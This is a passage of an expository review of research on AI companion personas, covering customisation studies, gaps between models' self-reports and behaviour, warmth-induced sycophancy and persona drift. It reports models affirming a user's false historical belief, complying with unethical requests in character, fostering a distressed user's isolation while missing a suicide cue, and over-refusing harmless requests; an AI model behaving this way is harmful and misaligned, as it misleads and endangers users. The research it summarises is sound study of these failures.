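The researchers checked the keys by having GPT-4o answer a personality questionnaire under all 243 combinations. Of the 1,215 trait scores, 92.3% fell in the intended third of the scale. All 93 misses were for traits set to medium, so a moderate personality seems to be the hardest to specify. But a model whose prompt describes it as talkative can pass the questionnaire by repeating its instructions, so the results don't establish how the assistant behaves in conversation.

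Participants planned for up to ten minutes, then rated their assistant on six measures. The table shows the chance, calculated from the study's test statistics, that a randomly chosen user of the medium assistant gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of another version. Ties count as half, and 50% would mean no difference.

| Measure | Medium rated above low | Medium rated above high |
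|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 72%* | 68%* |
| Intelligence | 66%* | 64%* |
| Human-likeness | 68%* | 62% |
| Intention to use | 68%* | 64% |
| Trust | 67%* | 59% |
| Enjoyment | 66%* | 56% |

\* Statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The medium assistant significantly outperformed the low version on all six measures, but it significantly outperformed the high version only on likeability and intelligence. This contradicts the abstract, in which the medium assistant significantly outperforms both extremes on all six. One participant described the high assistant's personality as "exhausting" and compared it to a teenage cheerleader.

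All five traits also varied together, so the low assistant was disagreeable and insecure as well as quiet. Few people want a travel planner like that, and its poor ratings are little evidence of how people would rate a companion that is quiet but kind. People may also want more warmth from a chatbot when they are in distress than when they are choosing a museum to visit.

Rahman and Desai also tested whether people prefer an assistant that resembles them. They scored similarity as 1 − d/√80, where d is the distance between the person's five trait scores and the assistant's, and √80 is the largest possible distance. The medium assistant counts as 3 on every trait, so for a person who scores 4, 4, 3, 4 and 3, d = √(1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0) = 1.73 and the similarity is 0.81. The same person's similarity is 0.63 to the high assistant, which counts as 5 on every trait, and 0.34 to the low assistant,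 which counts as 1.

People who were more similar to their assistant gave it higher ratings, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. But as the example illustrates, many people resemble the medium assistant most, so this largely repeats the previous finding. Once the researchers accounted for which version people used, similarity explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust (p = .049) and had no statistically clear relationship with the measures of liking. The experiment therefore gives little support for designing a companion to resemble oneself.

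### What changes when people customise a robot

*Customizing Robot Personality* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that people revise their first choices. The researchers had 79 visitors to a Chicago museum plan a party with a talking robot, either the humanoid NAO or a TurtleBot, which has an arm but no human shape. Thirty-nine visitors could set each of the robot's Big Five traits to low, mid or high before the first planning session and again before the second. The other 40 used a robot with every trait fixed at mid.

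After the first session, 28 of the 39 people changed their settings. On average they lowered extraversion by 0.26 and agreeableness by 0.38, and raised neuroticism by 0.36, on a scale with only three levels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people wanted a more emotionally complex robot after interacting with one. Or they may have chosen a cheerful, obliging robot and found it tiring, as some users of the high assistant did in *Vibe Check*. They would then have failed to predict their own taste, which matters as much to someone designing a companion as failing to predict the robot. Another possible explanation is that a slider at the top of its range can only go down.

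On seven-point scales, people who could customise the robot rated it as less authentic (4.09 against 5.40), less human in its social and emotional abilities (3.87 against 4.64) and less of an agent in its own right (5.14 against 5.96). But they reported more rapport with it (5.80 against 5.31, p = .044). The gain in rapport came from the TurtleBot, while the loss of human-likeness came mostly from the NAO. Enjoyment, attachment and plans to use the robot again did not differ clearly. One person who customised the NAO felt uncomfortable because "it felt odd deciding how the robot would interact with me".

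However, these comparisons mix the effect of choosing a personality with the effect of the personality itself. Most people with sliders ended up with a robot whose personality differed from that of the other group's robot, which had every setting at the midpoint. If many chose a very outgoing robot, that alone might have made it seem less authentic. Zhang and colleagues could have separated the two effects by giving each person without sliders a robot with settings that someone with sliders had chosen.

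Participants also rated how much the robot's personality had changed. People with sliders gave an average rating of 43, compared with 24 for people whose robot kept the same settings throughout. The difference suggests that customisation was noticeable. But the second group also reported some change, so a user's impression that a new setting has worked is weak evidence that it did.

### Designing a picture, and a chatbot that copies its user

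*The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of authorship, because its participants designed only the companion's picture. In this preregistered experiment (the researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance), 162 US adults chatted for ten minutes with a companion called Kagami, which ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. One group saw no picture, one chose from seven animal pictures, and one wrote a description that an image generator turned into a picture.

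Within each group, about half the participants talked to a chatbot with a fixed style, which its prompt described as "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". The rest talked to one that adapted to their style without their knowledge. Before each reply, software analysed small words such as pronouns and prepositions in the user's last five messages and wrote an instruction for the chatbot to match the user's style, for example by being casual and social. This technique, called language style matching, draws on research showing that people who get on well tend to use such words at similar rates.

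Rapport averaged 3.96 out of 5 among people who had described their own picture and 3.53 among those who had picked one from a gallery (p = .013), a gap of about half a standard deviation. Brandt and Wang conclude that creative control builds rapport. But neither group differed clearly from the people with no picture, whose average seems, from the test results, to lie between the two. The gallery may instead have lowered rapport. People who used it talked more about the AI system itself, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they were evaluating the chatbot instead of getting to know it. The type of picture made no clear difference to satisfaction, trust or the other outcomes.

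People rated the adaptive chatbot as less satisfying than the fixed one (p = .009, d = 0.35), less personal (p = .046) and less human (p = .022). They even rated it as less adaptive, at 3.74 out of 5 compared with 4.14 for the fixed one (p = .003, d = 0.48). This last result is the most convincing, because the other three come from a set of seven outcomes and none would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

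Brandt and Wang suggest that the shifts in style made the chatbot seem incoherent, as if it kept breaking character. This is plausible, and they label the analysis exploratory. They asked participants whether the chatbot had kept a consistent style but don't report the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people found the adaptive chatbot less coherent.

The result is also not much of a paradox, because on average the two chatbots matched their users' style equally well. The adaptive chatbot's only advantage was that its matching held up better over the conversation, while the fixed one's declined. The extra instructions may just have made a small model write worse replies, perhaps because a request for a casual tone clashed with a standing request for moderate formality. Brandt and Wang don't describe the prompts in enough detail to check this.

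Automatic style matching gives people designing a companion another thing to predict, because the companion's manner would depend partly on how they are writing at the time. They can't allow for this if they don't know about the matching.

### Why control may please people without helping them predict

The evidence that control makes people more satisfied is weak. Customisation raised rapport with only one of the two robots, and describing a picture raised rapport only when compared with picking one. Neither experiment found a clear gain in enjoyment or satisfaction. There are still good reasons to expect that control could make people feel better about a companion without making them better at predicting it, but these are inferences, because none of the four experiments measured people's predictions.

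People tend to value things more when they have put work into them, which psychologists call the IKEA effect. Brandt and Wang use this sense of ownership to explain their rapport result. As they describe the experiment, the user's text went to the image generator and not to the chatbot. Designing the picture may have made people feel closer to the companion, but it didn't teach them anything about what the companion would say.

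People who can adjust a companion's personality can also correct its behavior instead of predicting it, as Replika users can by changing the subject. In the Sydney study, a participant who raised the chatbot's decency found that it went from "borderline rude" to "respectful". But this works only for faults that the user notices and dislikes. Dana would have no reason to adjust a slider when her companion praised her generosity over the loan, because the praise was pleasant.

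Choosing a trait may also affect how people read the replies. Someone who has just turned up vibrancy is looking for liveliness and will probably find it. This would raise ratings of how well the companion matched its settings, even if the replies had barely changed.

On the other hand, moving one slider at a time and reading the next reply is a sensible way to learn what each slider does. One Sydney participant "clearly noticed shifts in cadence and tone", and people like that may well have become better at predicting replies. Researchers could test this by letting one group adjust a companion, giving a second group the same settings without the choice, and asking both groups to rate the companion and predict its replies to new messages. This would help show whether control improves people's predictions or only their opinion of the companion.

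## Tests of whether a model behaves as its persona instruction says

Researchers can also test a persona without asking anyone to design a companion. They put an instruction in the system prompt, give the model a questionnaire or a task, and compare the result with the instruction. Nobody predicts the model's behaviour in these tests, but they can show where the model fails to behave as intended or does something it wasn't asked to do.

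The easiest test to run is a personality questionnaire, like the one Rahman and Desai used to check their trait keys. But a model's answers about itself predict its behavior poorly.

### Why a questionnaire is easy to pass

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o for *Can LLM "Self-report"?*. Each prompt combined a job, such as travel planner or supportive companion, with five adjectives from the high or low end of one Big Five trait ("extremely kind, extremely honest"). Each chatbot filled in three personality questionnaires. Then 500 people talked to one chatbot each and rated its personality.

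The chatbots' answers to the three questionnaires correlated strongly with one another, at about 0.85 on average, but much less with the users' ratings. The correlation with the users' ratings was 0.58 for agreeableness and between 0.20 and 0.33 for the other four traits.

As with those trait keys, a model can pass the questionnaire by repeating its instructions. Zou and colleagues told the model to rate the items according to its personality description. In a conversation, the model has to turn "extremely kind" into a particular reply to someone who has failed an exam, and its training, the job instructions and the user's message also affect that reply. Some items also make little sense for a chatbot. One questionnaire includes "Love large parties", and a travel-planning chatbot's answer reveals little about how it will plan a trip.

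The correlations could be low even if the personas worked, because each chatbot had only one rater. One person's impression after a short chat is noisy, and noise pulls any correlation towards zero. A more direct check compares users' ratings of chatbots prompted to be high in a trait with ratings of chatbots prompted to be low in it. These are the averages for the supportive companions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

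| Trait | Prompt asked for a high level | Prompt asked for a low level |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.50 | 1.87 |
| Openness | 3.83 | 3.23 |
| Neuroticism | 2.27 | 1.70 |
| Extraversion | 3.93 | 3.50 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.93 | 3.97 |

Each average covers just ten chatbots, and given the spread of the ratings, only the gap in agreeableness is clearly larger than chance would produce. Users could easily tell a kind companion from an unkind one, but they saw no difference between companions described in their prompts as conscientious and those described as the opposite. A chatbot may have few chances to seem disorganised in a short talk about a personal problem.

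### Personas change manner more easily than decisions

Later studies tested models with tasks instead of relying on the users' impressions. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested two personas on 12 models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One persona was agreeable and the other had strong self-regulation, meaning self-control and a focus on goals.

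For the agreeable persona, the task measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma that had no objectively correct answer, then was given the same dilemma preceded by a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides. For the self-regulation persona, the model played a card game in which it chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. It was told that some cards would win points and others would lose them.

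Han and colleagues then tried to tell from a model's scores whether its prompt had contained the persona. This was easy with questionnaire answers, where an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt contained the agreeable persona by about 50. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. They couldn't identify the self-regulation persona from risk-taking in the card game either.

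The researchers conclude that personas mostly change how a model describes itself, which goes too far because the sycophancy task didn't measure the requested trait. They expected an agreeable persona to give way more often because agreeable people tend to conform. But someone who asks for an agreeable companion may want kindness without conformity, and would be pleased that the persona didn't give way more often. Users in the earlier study easily noticed agreeableness when they talked to a chatbot.

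The two studies are compatible if a persona changes a chatbot's manner more easily than its decisions. This difference matters for Dana, who wanted a kind friend who would still speak up. An instruction to be blunt might make her companion sound blunter without making it more likely to object to the loan.

The card game result is harder to dismiss, since self-control should affect gambling. But Han and colleagues combined all 12 models in this analysis, so if the persona made some models more cautious and others less so, the effects could have cancelled out.

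### Better questions, and the same conversation

Models' answers also matched their behaviour poorly when the questionnaire was written for language models rather than people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about language models' habits, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The 25 models answered consistently, but the average correlation between their answers and 151 people's ratings of samples of their behaviour was only 0.09. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

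*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap using scenarios written to match the questionnaire items. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most showed impulsive tendencies in the scenarios. Both studies compared different models, not different personas, so they provide evidence about whether a chatbot's description of itself is informative, but much weaker evidence about whether it follows a persona.

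Contreras also found that, on a trait called responsiveness, the models' answers about themselves correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models, but only at 0.18 with ratings by people. This weakens the evidence from any persona test that relies only on an AI judge.

More specific questions predicted behaviour better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models with questions about what the model intended to do in a particular task. Their questions were closer to "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully" than to a standard personality item such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". They ran each model under 54 combinations of conditions and checked whether runs with a stronger stated intention also showed more of the behaviour.

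When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlations between the model's answers and its behavior were 0.67 for honesty (whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy), 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. The correlations for standard personality items were no higher than 0.07. On average, the specific questions predicted the model's behavior about as well as they predict people's.

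But the model could see its own earlier answers, so it may have just stayed consistent with them. When the researchers put the task in a separate conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the correlation for honesty mostly remained, at 0.53. In a test of stereotyped word associations, runs in which a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to produce more biased associations, whether the test was in the same conversation or a new one.

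Testing a companion right after asking how it will behave is likely to make it look more predictable than it is. Suppose Dana asks her companion whether it would warn her about a bad decision, and it says yes. If she mentions a risky loan a minute later, that answer is still part of the text the model is continuing, so it may well warn her. In a new conversation next week, the answer will be missing unless the memory system has saved it.

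Kocielnik and colleagues also gave models 30 character descriptions from a collection called PersonaHub. The characters usually made a model's answers about itself more consistent between conversations, but they did not restore the link between those answers and its behaviour in any model that had lost it. In the two models that had kept the link, it became weaker. The researchers warn that customised chatbots may describe themselves differently without behaving differently. However, they chose the characters for variety in background, occupation and personality, not to make a model more honest or cautious, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when a persona instruction directly tells a model to be honest.

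### What warmth does to accuracy

Warmth is an obvious trait to want in a companion, and it is also the trait with the most worrying evidence of side effects. Most of that evidence comes from retraining, which changes the numbers inside a model that determine its output. Companies that make companions can retrain a model, but their users can usually only add text to its prompt, which seems to have smaller and less regular side effects.

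In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations with people in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. They then gave each warm model and its original the same questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

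The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest for trivia (4.9 points). The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average for every set, so it presumably describes particular models or conditions.

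The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added an expression of sadness to the question, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) gives an example in which a user suggests that Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm one invited the user to explore "this intriguing piece of history together" and claimed that declassified documents supported the idea.

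Retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone is unlikely to explain the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models had not simply become less capable, since they did about as well as the originals on standard exams in general knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on a general knowledge exam. A company that checked only those exams could miss the rise in errors.

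The reason warmth has this effect is less certain. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn it from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to protect a relationship, or that the people who rate replies during training may reward warmth over correctness. They acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. The questions also had clear right answers, unlike most of what people discuss with a companion. However, the researchers report early evidence that the warm models were too quick to affirm users who asked for personal advice.

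In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Ibrahim and colleagues put the warmth instructions in the system prompts of Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o without retraining the models. This experiment is the closest to what a companion's designer does. Accuracy often fell, but by less than after retraining and less consistently across models and tasks. The largest drops, up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, came when the user stated a wrong belief. A typical warm prompt probably lowers accuracy by less than these worst cases.

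A user who writes "be warm and supportive" may therefore make the companion less accurate, mainly when the user is already wrong about something. Retraining a model for warmth has a larger effect, so users of a platform that has done this may get a less accurate companion without asking for warmth.

### Side effects of other personas

Like requests for warmth, expert personas can have side effects. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave six models prompts that described an expert, such as a mathematician or a writer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short persona and 66.3% with a long one.

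The same kind of persona often improved performance on tasks that depend on style or on following instructions. On open-ended tasks that another model scored out of 10, expert personas raised the scores for extracting information from a text by 0.65 and for science and engineering by 0.60, but lowered the score for coding by 0.65. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens habits a model learned when it was trained to follow instructions, and interferes with recalling facts it learned earlier. This fits their results, but they didn't test the mechanism directly.

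A persona that described a safety monitor made models more cautious, raising the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53% to 71%. However, two models trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 refused nothing, with or without the persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the imitation training, which contained no safety examples and seems to have erased the tendency to refuse. Apparently, a persona can only strengthen behaviour that the model still has.

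These personas were job descriptions, and people don't usually choose a companion for its exam results. Even so, a designer who makes a companion a retired physicist shouldn't expect it to be better at physics, and it might be slightly worse.

Asking for one trait can also shift others. In *The Personality Illusion*, the self-regulation persona made models describe themselves as less agreeable and less open, and it raised their conscientiousness scores even more than their self-regulation scores. Han and colleagues measured these shifts only with questionnaires, so the shifts may not carry over to conversation.

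### The same persona in other words

Longer descriptions strengthened both the good and the bad effects in the expert-persona tests. The long safety persona raised refusals by 17.7 points on the set of harmful requests mentioned above, about twice as much as the shortest version (8.9 points), while the long expert personas reduced accuracy more than shorter ones did. A designer who expands a one-line persona into a page may therefore also change how often the model refuses harmful requests and how accurate it is.

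The wording of a trait can also affect how a model behaves. Han and colleagues described the agreeable persona in three ways, each taken from earlier research. All three descriptions strongly raised agreeableness on the questionnaire, but their estimated effects on sycophancy ranged from a slight decrease to a small but statistically significant increase.

A persona can turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small model, for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it reasoned that only one of the 36 outcomes gives less than 3 and correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3, and its answer scored 1.5 out of 10, compared with 9 without the persona.

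A pair of replies like this is weak evidence, because chance could have produced the same mistake without the persona. Researchers would have to run each version many times to separate the effect of wording from chance. They would also need versions that mean the same thing, but the comparisons above changed the length or the method of description as well. These experiments don't answer the simpler question of how much a companion's behavior changes when its designer swaps one synonym for another.

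The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that sycophancy also varied with the type of input, its perspective and how certain the user sounded. So to predict whether a companion will flatter them, designers also have to predict how they will word their messages to it.

### The same persona in other settings

An instruction that works in one role may do little in another. In the study of 500 chatbots, supportive companions seemed equally organised whether they were described as high or low in conscientiousness. Among travel planners, the same descriptions produced ratings of 4.60 and 3.20. A description of high agreeableness produced a rating of 4.50 for companions but only 3.27 for travel planners. These figures are rough because each group had only ten chatbots, but Zou and colleagues also found that how closely chatbots' self-descriptions matched users' impressions varied widely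 between jobs. A designer who adds "you help me plan my week" to a persona may change how its other traits come across.

Earlier text in a conversation can also affect a model's behavior, even when every setting stays the same. Kocielnik and colleagues compared how models behaved in a new conversation with how they behaved after answering the researchers' questions. The correlation was 0.98 for stereotyped word associations, so the earlier questions hardly affected those, but it was 0.45 for honesty, 0.41 for risk-taking and −0.02 for sycophancy. In three models the correlation for sycophancy was close to −1, meaning that the runs that were most sycophantic in one situation were least sycophantic in the other. Such a regular reversal can't be due to chance, but it might be due to how the researchers scored opposite versions of the task.

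The tests provide less evidence about temperature. Zou and colleagues set it to zero throughout, which removes most of the randomness but doesn't resemble ordinary companion use. Kocielnik and colleagues varied it between 0.2 and 0.9 in runs without character descriptions but fixed it at 0.2 in runs with them. Han and colleagues tested their personas at three temperatures, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on a single setting. Because they combined the results, however, their headline figures don't show how much a persona's effect changes as the temperature rises.

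### The same persona on other models

Some effects occur across several models. Retraining for warmth reduced accuracy in all five models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that prompted personas that made one model less safe tended to do the same to others, but the ranking of personas by safety could reverse when researchers set them through the model's activations.

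The size of a persona's effect varies with the model. Hu and colleagues found that models with more training in following system prompts gained more from a safety persona and lost more accuracy with an expert one. Putting the persona in the system prompt instead of the user's message also helped Llama, but made little difference for Qwen and Mixtral.

The link between stated intentions and behaviour varied the most. Within a single conversation, the average correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose behaviour tended to contradict its answers. The two models also differ in size and price class, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a newer version. Other models don't show steady improvement from version to version. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 4.5 Haiku were the only models whose answers still predicted behaviour in a separate conversation.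 The newer Llama 4 Maverick showed a stronger link than Llama 3.3 within a conversation, but its answers didn't predict its behaviour in a separate one.

Most of the models in these experiments came out in 2024 or 2025, and several are much smaller than the ones behind today's leading chatbots. Newer models may follow personas more faithfully, or they may do so more strongly but with larger side effects, as Hu and colleagues found among the models with the most training on system prompts. A designer whose platform switches to a new model would have to retest the persona to find out.

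## Tests of whether a persona lasts through long conversations and restarts

Someone who designs a companion usually tests it by sending a few messages and rewriting the persona until the replies sound right. During this test, the model's input contains little besides the persona. Weeks later, it may also contain tens of thousands of words of conversation, and the replies may have changed even though the persona hasn't been edited. A short test can't reveal this change, which is known as persona drift.

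### A hundred rounds in character

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested how far personas drift in conversations much longer than a typical trial. The study gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the spaceship computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. The models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini-2.5-flash. Each conversation ran for 102 rounds of one user message and one reply.

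In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is your favorite food or cuisine?" In the other half, the user sent requests that real people had made to chatbots, including one for a shortbread recipe and one for a four-day trip to Lyon.

The researchers describe a reply with the formula

r_t = f(p, h_{t−1}, u_t).

The model (f) generates the reply in round t from the persona (p), all messages and replies through the previous round (h), and the user's latest message (u). The persona is in the system prompt in every round, so the model never loses access to it as the history grows.

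To isolate the effect of conversation history, Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each conversation at ten points, from no history to all 102 rounds, and asked the same test questions after each cut. They set the temperature to zero so that random word choice couldn't explain a change in the answers. They also ran the tests without a persona to measure each model's default behaviour. Another AI model scored most of the answers.

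| Measure | Interviews with the character | Everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| How well replies in the conversation fit the character | Clearly worse only in the final rounds | Worse from round 7 onwards |
| Quality of answers to test questions about the character | Fell | Fell |
| Similarity to the model's default personality | Rose | Rose further |
| Refusals of unsafe requests | Rose more | Rose |
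| Refusals of harmless requests | Rose | Fell |

As the personas faded, the models moved towards their default behaviour rather than becoming erratic. Early on, Gemini's replies as Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, were marked by words like "Magnificent", while its default replies contained phrases like "As an AI". After the full conversations, pattern-finding software found 41% fewer such differences between replies with a persona and replies without one (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%).

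The conversations were also short enough for the persona to stay within the models' context windows. The longest was about 110,000 tokens, for a model that can read 262,000.

Drift made the models more cautious about unsafe requests. At the start, a model with a persona was more likely than the default to answer them, but after a long conversation its refusal rate reached or passed the default level. In the interviews, the models also refused harmless requests more often. With no earlier conversation, Gemma 3 27B in the role of the witch Mary Sibley helped a user stage a massacre for a TV show. After 102 rounds it refused, which a user who had tested the character only at the start wouldn't have expected.

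The results on refusals are the most reliable, because the AI judge agreed almost perfectly with a researcher who checked a sample (κ = 0.96, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement was moderate for answers about the character (0.44). It was only 0.12 for the quality of answers to general requests, so there is little reason to trust the finding that these answers improved as personas faded.

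The claim that everyday requests wear down a persona faster rests mainly on replies within the conversations, where the two groups of models were answering different questions. When the researchers asked both groups the same questions about the character, they found no significant difference. On the personality test, which also used the same questions for both groups, models that had handled everyday requests did end up closer to the default. Everyday requests probably do speed up drift somewhat, but part of the gap may arise because a request for a shortbread recipe gives a model less opportunity to express a vampire persona.

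### How far this applies to a home-made companion

Luz de Araujo and colleagues chose famous characters because it is easier to judge whether a reply fits them. A model's training data probably includes a lot about HAL 9000, but its only information about Dana's companion is what she wrote. A model might therefore lose a home-made persona more easily.

On the other hand, these characters are mostly vain, scheming or otherwise unlike a helpful assistant, so returning to the model's default changes them more. A companion described as kind and patient could return to that default without its user noticing much. The traits most at risk would be those the default lacks, such as sarcasm, or the willingness to object that Dana hoped for. This is a guess, but it fits a later study of simulated students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), in which the researchers left out students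 with mild symptoms because earlier work had found negligible drift in them.

*Persistent Personas?* also used a fixed script for the user's messages. The simulated user never reacted to a reply, returned to an earlier subject or complained that the character sounded wrong, as a real user might. The 102 rounds were longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot logs, but people may talk to a companion for months.

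Larger models held their personas better, but even the largest drifted significantly. All seven are older models by now, but the September 2026 study of simulated students also found drift in a set of four models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

### Fading attention to the system prompt

One proposed cause of drift is that the persona gets less of the model's attention as the conversation grows. To generate each token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights were equal, a 100-token persona would get 10% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 1% in a text of 10,000.

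The best-known evidence comes from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and used short programs to check whether each copy still followed its prompt. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 both drifted significantly within eight rounds. The LLaMA chatbot also began to follow its partner's system prompt, although it had seen only the partner's messages.

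Li and colleagues then measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. That share stayed roughly level while the chatbot was writing and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. It would have declined smoothly if the length of the conversation were the only cause, so the other speaker's text seems to matter more than length alone. But the published measurements come from one of the model's many attention components in 12 conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that the results show only that drift and fading attention occur together.

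They also tried to reverse the effect by raising the system prompt's share of attention, π, to π^k, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. The chatbot then followed its instructions better but scored lower on a general knowledge exam. This is evidence that attention affects how well the chatbot follows instructions, but it doesn't establish that fading attention caused the drift, because increasing attention could help even if the drift had another cause.

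Later work gives another reason to doubt that length is the main cause. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) inserted an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best, into long sessions in which people had written software with an AI assistant. They compared the answers with those the model gave after meaningless filler text of the same length. In one example, the model said it had no preferences after the filler but chose Python after the real session. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like their usual selves, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler.

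Ding and colleagues often found the gap at the earliest point they measured, and it did not grow steadily afterwards. The filler did less damage, so length alone does not explain the gap. These models had no assigned persona, though, so the experiment concerns changes in their default manner rather than the loss of a character someone wrote.

### The pull of the default character

The second proposed cause is that training gives a model a strong default character that it tends to return to. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's activations while it played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and while it behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the average activation during normal behaviour minus the average activation during the roles, calculated much like a persona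 vector.

Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to take on other identities. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but after a push it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Pushing towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers in the voice of a malicious character.

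In one of their conversations, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it complied with several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research a portfolio, and Qwen's activations moved back into the default assistant range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns. This is a single case, but it matches the drift that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found during everyday requests.

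The evidence therefore favors the pull of the default over fading attention as an explanation of where a persona drifts. It is less clear why that pull grows stronger over a conversation. The two causes could also work together, if the system prompt's weakening influence leaves more room for habits from training. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) attributes drift in its own system to such a combination, with recent text and the base model's habits overriding a backstory set in the first turn.

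### Emotional talk can push a model the other way

Lu and colleagues also ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with another AI model playing the user and no system prompt for the models being tested. The models stayed close to their default when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

In one therapy-like conversation, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Nobody had asked Qwen to be a devoted partner, but it presented itself as someone who would always listen and promised "I will be with you forever". It also missed a possible reference to suicide. Dana's companion may have been drifting in the same direction when it told her that her friends didn't understand her.

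A persona far from the default isn't always harmful. A model playing an angel is about as far from the default as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers. On prompts that assign a malicious persona, Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers by almost 60% by keeping the model's activations from moving too far from the assistant end. This didn't lower the model's scores on four tests of ability. Like the trait charts in the forecasting study, the method requires access to the model's activations.

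Drift in these experiments seems to depend strongly on the user's latest message, which alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. So a companion may sound quite different when its user is having a bad evening than it did that morning, when the same user asked for a recipe.

In these experiments, everyday requests shifted assigned characters towards the model's default persona, while emotional talk shifted models without an assigned character away from it. None of the experiments gave a model a warm, user-designed persona and then had a long emotional conversation with it, which is what many companion users do. In that situation, the persona might fade or become more intense than its designer wanted.

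### When another model plays the user

Li et al. and Lu et al. both used AI models in place of human users, and the choice of partner can affect the result. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies settled into a style recognisably its own, whatever the topic. This also happened when the researchers removed the instructions to argue for or against.

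When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's usual style, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku changed little and strongly influenced its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

A chatbot that drifts while talking to another chatbot may therefore be copying its partner as well as losing its persona. Lu and colleagues partly guarded against this by using three different models as the user, and found the same pattern with each. The fixed script in *Persistent Personas?* avoids the problem, but the scripted user never reacts to what the chatbot says.

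### A persona that survives only in the history

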